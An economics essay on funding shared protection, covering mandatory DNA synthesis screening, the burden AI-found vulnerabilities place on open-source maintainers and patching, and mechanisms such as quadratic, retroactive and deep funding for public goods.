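Now suppose that a company that drops screening can offer lower prices and faster delivery, and so takes $4 million of profit from its rivals. After an expected loss of $3 million, it is $1 million ahead, whereas with screening it would be $1 million behind. It will therefore drop screening even if all the others screen. The others reason in the same way, and once everyone has dropped screening, nobody has an advantage and each company expects to lose $3 million. In this example, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma once the extra business is worth more than $2 million. A published standard cannot solve it because each company gains by breaking the standard. A mandate can, if the expected penalty for skipping screening is larger than the gain.

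The industry seems to have both problems. Nearly all the sellers and scientists Hovde and colleagues interviewed said that the biggest burden of screening was uncertainty about what counts as good enough. Companies did not know whether they were spending more than their competitors, and scientists did not know which orders a seller would question or what proof it would want. A clear standard would help with that even if nobody enforced it. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company, describes the other problem in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He writes that screening delays some orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, and that "providers that skip screening may win the order". He wants Congress to regulate his industry.

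### How much of the market screens

The honour system in Gammack's title is the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry association whose members agree to screen sequences and verify customers. But each company keeps its own database of flagged sequences, and companies differ in how they handle a match.

Hovde and colleagues cite an expert estimate that 20 per cent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. That figure is somewhat suspect because it may simply be what is left over from the consortium's long-standing claim that its members represent about 80 per cent of the world market. RAND traced the 80 per cent claim to 2009 and found that nobody had verified it. By one recent estimate, five large companies, all consortium members, have about 45 to 50 per cent of world revenue. The count of companies is much less reassuring. A map by the non-profit International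 Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) lists 1,000 companies in 81 countries. It records 69 as screening and 16 as not screening, and the practices of the rest are largely unknown. The number of companies that do not screen matters more than their share of orders when a buyer is shopping around to avoid screening.

Cost is now a weaker reason to skip screening. IBBIS gives away a screening tool called the Common Mechanism, and SecureDNA and SeqScreen Nano are also free. Several firms sell commercial versions, some of which handle the whole process, including customer checks. In the example of the ten companies, cheaper tools reduce the $1 million that a company saves by skipping screening, but it can still gain by accepting an order that a rival has refused.

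### Is screening worth what it costs?

The most cited estimate comes from a December 2025 study by Paul-Enguerrand Fady and others for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It found that mandatory screening in the United Kingdom would bring £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent. According to Hovde and colleagues, the study followed the government's standard method, assumed that the rule would cover all but the shortest strands, and counted the lower risk of pandemics, toxin releases and other biological incidents as a benefit.

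RAND adapted the British model to the EU. Its version covers ten years and assumes that checking a flagged order costs €100. It counts legitimate research that screening delays, prevents or drives abroad as a cost, and it allows for attackers who try repeatedly, including with sellers outside the EU. In the model, voluntary guidance brings net benefits of €193 million a year, compared with €1.1 billion for a rule covering only EU-funded research and its suppliers, and €4.6 billion for a mandate covering everyone. Most of the gain comes from closing the last gaps, which fits the weakest-link argument.

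RAND estimates the benefit of the screening mandate at €6 for every €1 spent. If that ratio covers all the costs in the model, those costs total about €0.9 billion a year, roughly the size of the whole EU market for synthetic DNA and RNA. A total that high is hard to reconcile with the usual claim that screening is cheap. RAND calls its cost figures conservative and notes that some companies report paying only $20 to check a customer.

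The benefits are far less certain than the costs because they depend on the chance of an event that has not happened. With a ratio of 3.5, the British mandate would only break even if the study had overstated the prevented harm by that factor. An error that large is easy to imagine. Hovde and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skills to assemble a pandemic virus. A campaign sheet from the same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), says that about 100,000 can engineer one. Two of the three people who wrote the first document work for the organisation that published the second. Sentinel Bio, which commissioned RAND's study, wants more screening. Even so, a pandemic costs so much that screening would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of one very slightly.

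### Federal money as a lever

A government that funds much of a country's biology research can change what sellers do without regulating them, by telling the scientists it funds to buy only from companies that screen. In the example above, skipping the checks left a company $1 million ahead. If it also lost federally funded customers worth $3 million, it would end up $2 million behind, and screening would again be the cheaper choice.

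The White House issued a DNA synthesis screening policy on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers, whereas the framework it replaces let suppliers vouch for themselves. Certified suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. A grantee that violates the policy can now lose its funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation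 can count against a whole university.

The policy binds only buyers who receive federal funding. Private laboratories, companies and individuals without it can still buy from anyone, and a seller that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. A malicious buyer would look for such a seller. A later administration can also rewrite the policy, and NIST's part of the work depends on continued funding from Congress.

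### The bills in Congress, and what Britain and the EU have done

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would cover the rest of the American market. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January 2026. It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write binding rules for every company, foreign or domestic, that sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, to anyone in the United States. The companies would have to screen orders against an official list of sequences and verify their customers. Auditors would check their work and send test orders at random intervals.

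Under the bill, a company that broke the rules could be fined up to $750,000, and an individual up to $500,000. In the ten-company example, the fine alone would not be enough, because skipping the checks is worth $2 million a year. A court order to stop the violation would be a stronger deterrent, and so would the loss of certification, because the company would also lose every customer with federal funding.

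The bill is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 3741 (119th) Congressional Activities*. In August, House members introduced their own version, H.R. 10197. By mid-November the Nuclear Threat Initiative was asking the sponsors to merge the two bills and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. Since unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

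A milder bill, H.R. 3029, has got further. The House passed it in July 2026, and BillTrack50 shows it has reached the Senate. It would give NIST $5 million a year to develop screening standards with industry. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* promotes it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". The standards would reduce uncertainty about what screening is good enough, but companies could still gain by ignoring them.

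Britain also has only voluntary guidelines, which it published in October 2024. When a member of Parliament asked about the £3.50 study, Lord Vallance answered for the government that it was monitoring how many companies followed the guidelines (*Genetics*, 2026). In December 2025, the European Commission proposed mandatory screening as part of its Biotech Act, which was still under negotiation in March 2026.

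None of these measures applies to a company that sells only in countries without rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep selling to the United States, even without a treaty. In January 2026, only one Chinese company had declared that it followed the American government's voluntary framework.

### Would a mandate protect the big companies?

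Large companies that ask for regulation may expect to gain from it. Suppose audits and paperwork cost every company $200,000 a year. That is 0.2 per cent of sales for a company that sells $100 million of DNA a year, and 10 per cent for a newcomer that sells $2 million. The large companies already screen, so a mandate would add little to their costs, but it would add a lot to those of some competitors. Hopkins, who works at a Johns Hopkins centre that supports S. 3741, also lists regulatory capture among the risks.

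Hovde and colleagues reply that the structure of the market makes capture unlikely. Four companies hold a large share of the bulk market, and the scale of their factories keeps newcomers out. Dozens of smaller companies make long or difficult sequences, for which screening is a small part of the cost. All four large companies could afford to comply and would still compete with one another. Free tools keep the burden low, and regulators could accept simpler paperwork from start-ups that already work closely with each customer.

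This reply comes from advocates of the mandate, and their own case for it supports part of the objection. They argue that screening may be more cost-effective in the United States than in Britain because larger companies can spread fixed costs over more orders, an advantage that small companies lack. Companies using the free tools also still need skilled staff to review flagged orders. Still, the advocates' account of the market makes it seem unlikely that screening at today's prices would drive many companies out. It is harder to predict how demanding the rules will become, since the Commerce Department would revise them at least every two years and consult industry experts on the list of sequences.

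A screening rule that raises a cheaper rival's prices can be called "levelling the playing field" or "raising rivals' costs". The first description is fairer if the rival was cheaper because it skipped a check that protects other people, and the second is fairer if the rule requires more screening than safety needs.

S. 3741 would centralise the power to set the rules in a public body, but many companies could still make DNA and many people could still buy it. That is looser than Bostrom's proposal for a small number of closely monitored providers. But companies could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a record of legitimate work, so an independent researcher or a new company without one might wait longer.

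## Open-source software: who pays to fix shared code

Customers and funders can refuse to buy from a DNA company that skips its checks. Few people can put that kind of pressure on the maintainers of open-source software, because few people pay them. Anyone may read open-source code, copy it and build it into their own products for free. The maintainers, many of whom work in their spare time, decide what goes into a program, judge reports of flaws and publish the fixes, or patches.

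In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source library that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The flaw could expose passwords and private keys, and it had been in released versions for two years. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's finances, wrote that OpenSSL usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. It earned more from consulting contracts, but only one person worked on it full time. Within weeks, large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, pledged $3.9 million over three years to OpenSSL and other neglected projects. Each company pledged about $100,000 a year, which any of them could have afforded before Heartbleed, when they already used software of this kind.

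### Why firms spend too little on security

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in 2001 that security often fails because the people who protect a system are not the ones who lose when it breaks. In his example, when a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain the burden of proof was on the customer and was almost impossible to meet, so British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security. Companies that hold personal data are in a similar position. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites later work by Anderson and Tyler Moore for the point that a company is rarely liable for the losses other people suffer when card numbers or addresses leak.

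Free riding makes this worse. Applying Varian's rules to software, Anderson and Moore treat programming as a weakest-link problem, because the most careless programmer can let an attacker in, while the search for flaws depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Because one good patch serves every user, writing patches is closer to a best-shot problem, the kind in which effort is most undersupplied.

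Even without free riders, a firm should spend less on security than its expected loss. In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, for the two broad families of risk curves they studied, a firm should spend at most 1/e (about 37 per cent) of that loss. For example, if spending *z* cuts a firm's expected loss from *L* to *L*e^(−*kz*), the firm should stop when another dollar saves only a dollar, which happens at *z* = ln(*kL*)/*k*. As a share of *L* this is ln(*kL*)/(*kL*), which never exceeds 1/e. Other researchers have since constructed risk curves for which a firm should spend more than this limit.

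Suppose a firm expects to lose $1 million from a breach, and every $255,000 it spends on protection halves the risk. It should spend about $368,000, leaving an expected loss of about $368,000. If protection were much cheaper or much less effective, it should spend less. If the breach would also cost customers and other outsiders an expected $9 million, the firm should spend $1.2 million to minimise everybody's losses. That is more than its own entire expected loss, and it would cut the remaining risk to a tenth of what it would be at $368,000. But the firm has no reason to spend more than $368,000 if it counts only its own losses. An unpaid maintainer, who loses almost nothing when somebody else's server is breached, has even less reason to pay for protection.

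### Spending to be a harder target than the neighbours

Gordon and Loeb took the threat as given. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, adds an attacker who responds to the defender, and both sides choose how much AI to deploy. The attacker's AI strengthens attacks and weakens existing defences, so the more AI a defender deploys, the more the attacker can gain by undermining it.

The main result concerns a defender with *N* entry points, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. If the defender has a fixed capacity to process warnings and divides it among them, the starting balance between the two sides is

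R = α*N* / (δ*s*[1 + γ(*N* − 1)])

where α is the strength of the attacker's AI, δ*s* is the strength of the defender's, and γ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a warning at one entry point helps detection at the others. When R is above 1, another unit of effort does more for the attacker than for the defender. With α = 1, δ*s* = 2 and ten entry points, R is 5 if the defender connects no warnings, about 2.6 if γ is 0.1, and 0.5 if every warning helps everywhere. With full connection it stays at 0.5 for a hundred entry points or a thousand.

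Bono proves this for a single defender, then argues by analogy about many. Attackers choose the target with the highest expected payoff, so a firm that hardens itself partly sends them to somebody else. The firm gains more than society does, so it spends too much. Firms would all detect attacks better if they pooled their warnings, but each captures only part of the benefit, so they share too little. Bono acknowledges that he has not derived either claim from a model with several defenders. In a 2016 study of networks, Acemoglu and two colleagues had already analysed how security spending diverts attackers, so the claim about overspending has some independent support.

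A firm can therefore spend too little on preventing harm to its customers and too much on being a less attractive target than other firms. Patching shared code doesn't divert attackers to other firms, because the patch removes the flaw from every target that installs it. Shared detection can't replace patching because, as Bono notes, when an attacker gets in through a supplier's software, pooled warnings can limit only what the attacker does afterwards.

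### When AI made finding flaws cheap

Finding a serious flaw used to take skilled people a lot of time, and some projects paid for the work. One was curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the rewards in January 2026 because the project was receiving so many worthless AI-generated reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A few months later, reports were still arriving in large numbers, but most were accurate. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026.

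In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in the first month. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records how many of these projects' flaws the company had reported and maintainers had patched by 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for 2 November.

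| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 (high and critical only) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (high and critical only) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The reports include 1,129 in May and 3,225 in November that no outside firm had checked. Some maintainers had asked for all the reports at once.

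The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,450. In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. The reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public. Some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. By November the first reason no longer applied to the 1,596 flaws reported by May. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, about 60 per cent would still have been open, apart from any that Anthropic later dropped as duplicates.

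No outside firm had reviewed roughly 28,000 other candidates, and no maintainer had received them. Anthropic says that human checking limits the pace. Until somebody checks these candidates, Anthropic, a private company, holds a long list of possible weaknesses in widely used software.

### Has anyone fixed more than 217 of them?

The security company VulnCheck counts far fewer fixes. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the total at 217 out of 37,966 findings, with only 15 added since September, and calls this a "staggering failure". The number comes from Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that it has reported or plans to report.

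Anthropic's dashboard gives 629 patches for the same date. The two counts differ on fixes, but their totals for flaws reported to maintainers are nearly the same. Infosecurity Magazine, working from VulnCheck's analysis, lists 4,866 reported flaws without a fix, which together with the 217 makes 5,083, against 5,087 on the dashboard. The gap in fixes already existed in September, when VulnCheck noted that the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. On the dashboard's figures, maintainers patched about 200 more flaws in those two months, so fixing had not stalled.

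Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity's request for comment by the time the article appeared, and its published definitions do not establish why the two counts differ. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once a fix lands after the report. A flaw's details appear in the ledger only when its disclosure period ends, so the ledger may lag behind. Either count should be divided by the number of flaws reported to maintainers, not by 37,966, because maintainers cannot act on reports they have not received. By the dashboard's count, they had fixed only 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them, and by the ledger's, only 4 per cent.

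VulnCheck also found that entries marked as duplicates had risen from two to more than 1,600, and took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as repeats of the company's own findings. VulnCheck has a stronger objection to the 94 per cent of checked findings that Anthropic counts as real, because that figure includes flaws that were already known and flaws that maintainers will probably never fix. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure.

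According to VulnCheck, attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. This could mean that the flaws were not very dangerous, or that maintainers fixed them in time.

### Paid engineers and volunteers

Companies have fixed flaws in their own code much faster than open-source maintainers have. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used its Claude Opus 4.7 model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 700 a week. In the 23 weeks between May and November, open-source maintainers patched 532 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, or about 23 a week. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic does not say how many companies were involved or how severe their flaws were. It says the companies were faster because they were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes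 usually depend on volunteers and on a slower process of private disclosure.

Openness itself does not seem to slow fixes. The Firefox browser is open source, but Mozilla pays engineers to maintain it, and they fixed 271 flaws in a single release while testing Mythos Preview.

Volunteers can spend longer judging a vulnerability report than fixing the flaw. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says each report takes hours or days to assess, but the fix is usually quick once he and his colleagues have confirmed the problem. The sender may have spent a few minutes and a little machine time. This is an externality like those in the first section, except that the person who imposes the burden is usually trying to help.

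Maintainers' security workload has grown quickly. OpenSSL's security inbox used to receive about nine messages a month, and by August 2026 it was receiving about 70. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, said in May that the kernel's private security list had become almost unmanageable because different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws.

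Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, announced that the curl project's maintainers would accept no security reports from 1 July to 3 August. According to LinuxBot, in *Stenberg*, people with a paid support contract were exempt. So only paying customers could submit security reports during the pause, although the project had never charged for its code. Afterwards Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called the pause "possibly our best project decision in a long while". The risk was that an attacker might find a flaw during the pause while people who would have reported it had to wait.

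The curl project could not ignore the reports for good. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) explains that the project has no legal duty to fix anything, but its reputation depends on doing so, and he and a few others sell support to customers who expect secure releases. These contracts show that some maintenance can be funded through a market. They give the sellers a reason to keep curl safe, and everybody else gets the same code for free.

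In October Anthropic began offering maintainers a faster service, OSS Scanner, which sends them the model's findings without a human check. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 85 of 97 sampled findings met the criteria for disclosure. The curl project signed up, and on 5 November it received one email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low severity, and 23 ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Even at two hours each, the 45 would take one person more than two working weeks. By VulnCheck's count a few days later, the maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, with others still to assess.

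That is a much lower rate than Anthropic's 94 per cent, but the two rates measure different things. Anthropic's outside reviewers start with the flaws that look most serious and check whether each is real. Maintainers also judge whether a flaw matters for security, and many real bugs do not. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which rules out many of the projects that most need help.

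GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its parent company Microsoft tried doing the checking themselves. Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot covering six projects in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. The AI flagged 9,791 possible problems, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*, and the maintainers received 99 reports, each with a proposed fix. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) adds that seven researchers spent about two days per project checking the findings by hand. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99, and 14 of those fixes had reached an official release.

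A fix rate of 56 per cent is far above Glasswing's 12 per cent, but all six projects came from a list of projects that GitHub already funds, and six projects are easier to look after than 680. GitHub's security team also does the checking itself. Peter Stöckli, a researcher on the team, says in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026) that maintainers fix 95 per cent of what the team reports. He attributes this partly to the team answering questions, helping to write the fix and testing it. Maintainers seem able to fix a good deal more when whoever finds the flaws does more of the checking and fixing.

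### A patch protects only those who install it

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs nearly 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Higgins reports in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* that OpenAI researchers had discovered a vulnerability in PHP that month. News of the flaws leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes came out, the only successful attacks SC Media UK reported were on a researcher's decoy servers.

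*The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) points out that PHP depends on a few people working in their free time, and argues that the companies that use it should contribute money and staff. Companies set up a foundation in 2021 that pays some of PHP's developers, but its budget is tiny compared with what websites that run on PHP earn.

Money for maintainers would not have solved the whole problem, because every website also had to install the fix. Even well-funded companies take time to do this. The Linux kernel's developers fixed a serious flaw in mid-October 2026, but Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) found that Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for millions of machines, still listed their versions as vulnerable on 31 October. Once a fix is public, anyone can study it to learn what was wrong, so a delay after its release can be more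 dangerous than a delay before it.

Many organisations are much slower. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19 per cent had trained any staff in security during the past year. They call such firms "trailing-edge organizations" and suggest that their neglect has been fairly rational, because vulnerable firms have outnumbered skilled attackers and most could expect to be left alone. If AI makes each attack cheaper, attackers will find smaller targets worth the trouble, and these firms will no longer be able to expect that.

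Over a longer period, making flaws easier to find could favour defenders. Murphy and Stone describe a model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe in which extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first, because each side finds different flaws. It later helps defenders, because a program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws and a thorough defender can find them all. But programs do keep changing, and the result also depends on somebody fixing the flaws the defender finds and users installing the fixes.

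### Coalitions, a clearinghouse and a law

At least five industry coalitions formed between May and July 2026. The largest, IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, has $5 billion and 20,000 engineers, and its early customers include Goldman Sachs, JPMorganChase and Visa. When a customer reports a flaw in the version of a package it uses, Red Hat writes and tests a fix for that version. Another coalition, Athena, is led by the software company Chainguard and began when two large banks, using AI, found more flaws than they could fix. Its members share the flaws they find and get repaired versions before the flaws become public.

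These schemes avoid free riding by reserving the early benefit for participants. They have attracted a lot of money, which supports the open-market view that firms will pay for a defence once somebody sells it. Outsiders also gain something, because Lightwell and Athena coordinate their fixes with the original projects, and IBM gives universities and charities free access to part of its service. But a small firm or public hospital outside the coalition may get a fix later than a member bank does.

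The Linux Foundation's Akrites is closer to a public good. It is meant to collect findings from many sources, including Red Hat and Chainguard, and provide a shared team to help the original maintainers deal with them. A single channel could remove the duplicates that Torvalds complained about. Much less money goes directly to this kind of work. In March the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and others, 1/400 of the sum behind Lightwell.

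Anthropic added a $35 million fund in August. TNW (2026) reports that it will pay for patching, automating that work, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. According to SecurityWeek, the fund consists of Claude credits for organisations that help maintainers. Credits can pay for draft patches and a first sorting of reports, but not for maintainers' time. Anthropic and Google also have a stake in this work because both rely heavily on open-source code, according to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*.

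The American government launched its own programme, Gold Eagle, in July. Infosecurity Magazine describes a planned clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, involving the country's cybersecurity agency, the Treasury, the Department of Defense and private companies. A public clearinghouse could decide which flaws are most urgent and ensure that a small company hears about them as early as a bank does. The White House said the programme would use the government's existing authorities and resources, which leaves open who would pay the people writing the fixes. The clearinghouse would also centralise knowledge of unpatched flaws in a public body, so anyone who broke into it could steal a list of the country's weak points. Intelligence and military agencies sometimes keep such flaws secret for their own operations, so outsiders would need some assurance that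 the clearinghouse passes on everything it receives.

The European Union has put the duty on companies that sell products containing software. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required them to report flaws that attackers are actively using, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From December 2027 they must also design products securely and provide security updates. Serious breaches of the Act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover. Volunteers who publish code without selling it are exempt. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written.

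This resembles the standard of due care that Varian recommended for weakest-link systems, and it assigns the duty to firms that have revenue to pay for the work. The sharing rule also makes it harder for a manufacturer to repair its own copy and leave other users exposed. But nothing obliges manufacturers to fund the projects they rely on. Some may just send maintainers more reports and compliance questions, so in the short run the law could increase the workload it is meant to reduce. The law also generally does not cover a company that only runs PHP on its own website, because the company is not selling a product.

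## Defensive acceleration: funding defences without a central planner

The European law requires manufacturers to fix flaws but gives volunteer maintainers no money. Vitalik Buterin has worked for years on ways to pay people like them without putting anyone in charge of the budget. He treats this as part of his programme of defensive acceleration, or d/acc.

Buterin's *d/acc* (2025), the follow-up to his 2023 essay, again argues that free societies do best where defence is easy. Where attack is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest rules the rest. Easy defence is not enough to keep people free, because a castle is hard to attack but its lord rules the peasants who shelter there. His models are Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia where people lived for centuries beyond the reach of lowland states.

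He also argues that a central protector can itself be the danger, and gives three examples from Covid-19. Research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne, and compulsory distancing and vaccination set off a political backlash that may last for decades. Scientists still dispute whether research caused the pandemic. The airborne example is stronger, because one authority's mistake led many countries to scrub surfaces when they should have been cleaning the air. But vaccines arrived quickly partly because a few governments spent billions in advance, which is evidence in favour of central funding.

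Buterin illustrates the alternative with an imagined outbreak in 2042. Buildings already filter their air heavily, and a software update lets pocket air testers detect the new virus. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies out. That response is enough if the filters have already greatly reduced transmission. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect two others, and 60 per cent of infected people stop passing the virus on. Each case then leads to 0.8 new ones, and the outbreak shrinks. If each would otherwise have infected three, each case leads to 1.2 new ones, and the outbreak grows.

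### Why these defences are hard to sell

Companies usually earn money from something only they control, such as a patent or a platform. Buterin likes vaccine recipes that any laboratory can copy because they give nobody that control, but this also puts investors off. He concedes that removing central points of control undermines many ordinary business models. Some projects that his charitable fund Balvi supports have built businesses on open-source work, but the leading projects in most of the fields he cares about, including vaccines, are proprietary.

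Taxes could fund defences instead, but Buterin accepts the criticism that governments have used public goods to justify heavy-handed planning. He also accepts that the money tends to go to projects that sound good and to insiders skilled at social politics. He wants a mechanism that funds public goods about as accurately and openly as markets fund private ones.

### Quadratic funding

Buterin and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed quadratic funding in 2018. A government or donor puts up a matching pool, and members of the public give to the projects they value. If the contributions to a project are *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the project receives

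F = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project receives $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, so the project receives $100 and the pool adds nothing.

The formula is designed to remove the incentive to free-ride. Normally, someone who gives a cent buys a cent's worth of defence and shares the benefit with everybody. Under quadratic funding, an extra cent from one of those 100 donors adds about a dollar to the project. Each donor therefore keeps giving until another dollar for the project is worth only a cent to them. At that point, another dollar is worth a dollar to all 100 together, so spending should stop there.

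The same holds when donors differ. If the project's last dollar is worth *v* to a donor, that donor gives until √*c* = *v*√F. Summing over all donors gives √F = √F × (the sum of the *v*'s), so the *v*'s must add up to 1.

This result assumes that the pool can always pay and that donors know how much everyone else values the project. Freitas and Maldonado showed in 2024 that when donors don't know this, the outcome is efficient only under very special conditions, and gets worse as the number of people grows. Real pools also run out, and if the pool can cover only a tenth of the match, that extra cent adds about 11 cents instead of a dollar, so people again stop giving too early.

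Cheating is a more practical problem. Somebody who gives $100 to their own project gets $100 back, but if they split it among 100 fake accounts, the project receives $10,000. Real people can collude in the same way. The project's owner could give 100 friends a dollar each to donate, pay each of them $50 for doing so, and still come out $4,900 ahead.

Identity checks can stop fake accounts, though whoever runs the checks then decides who counts as a person. To limit collusion, Buterin suggested calculating the match for each pair of donors. The $9,900 match in the example equals $2 for each of the 4,950 pairs among 100 people. The organisers can reduce the match for any pair who keep giving to the same projects, since those two may be acting together. However, this also reduces the match for honest members of a close community.

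Even honest donors give to what they have heard of. Buterin acknowledges that quadratic funding quickly becomes a popularity contest, in which projects campaign heavily while obscure software that everybody depends on gets nothing. Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL would probably have done badly in such a contest. Defences against attacks that have never happened face the same problem.

Gitcoin, the best-known platform to use the formula, says it has directed more than $60 million to projects since 2019, much of it to software for Buterin's blockchain, Ethereum. The total is evidence that people will use the mechanism for years, but it is little evidence of whether the right projects got the money.

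The mechanism also does not specify who funds the pool. The hundred donors in the example choose the project but supply only 1 per cent of its money. The rest comes from the pool's funder, who usually also decides which projects are eligible.

### Retroactive funding and deep funding

Retroactive funding pays for work that has already proved useful. Its supporters argue that people can agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be. Unlike an advance market commitment, it doesn't require funders to specify beforehand what they want. The drawback is that developers need income in the meantime, and potential lenders have to guess what later judges will like.

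Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, has run the largest trials. It paid out $1 million in 2021. In its third round, in January 2024, it gave 501 projects tokens then worth roughly $100 million. About 140 selected voters, known as badge holders, had to judge more than 600 applications. Spending half an hour on each would have taken a voter over 300 hours, so they can't have studied most of the projects closely. In the next round, Optimism asked badge holders to vote on measures of impact instead of individual projects. Buterin thinks a small expert group makes popularity matter less but personal ties to the voters matter more.

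His latest attempt, deep funding, is based on the observation that people are bad at answering global questions. In a well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 of them. Jurors in deep funding therefore answer local questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Their combined answers form a map of which projects depend on which others.

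For example, suppose a web browser receives $100,000 and jurors attribute half its value to two libraries it uses, one three times as important as the other. The more important library is credited with $37,500. If a fifth of that library's value comes from a small tool maintained by one volunteer, $7,500 of the credit goes to the volunteer, even if no donor has heard of the tool.

A large map has too many links for a jury to judge. Anyone can submit an AI model that estimates all of them, while each juror judges only a small random sample. The final result is the weighted combination of models that best fits the jury's answers. This gives jurors time to think, and no single model determines the result. But the jury's blind spots affect the whole map, and someone still has to pick the jurors and the outcome that the map starts from. The first trial offered about $250,000, which is too little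 to show how well the method would resist manipulation by people who stand to gain large sums.

### How people paid for shared protection before

Private groups have in many cases provided public goods without any such formula. The most famous case is British lighthouses, which Ronald Coase described in a 1974 study. He found that private individuals had built 34 of the 46 lighthouses operating in 1820. Ships paid a toll when they reached port. Economists had used the lighthouse as a standard example of something only a government could supply, since a captain can see the light without paying.

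The toll depended on the Crown granting the right to collect it and on ships having to dock somewhere. A port is the kind of central control point that Buterin wants to avoid.

The economist Eli Dourado described a more recent case in *Internet Security Without Law* (2012). Internet service providers had developed informal rules for dealing with malicious traffic and enforced them largely without courts. A network that tolerated spammers or criminals could lose its connections to other networks. In November 2008, providers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company that many spammers used, and worldwide spam temporarily fell by more than half.

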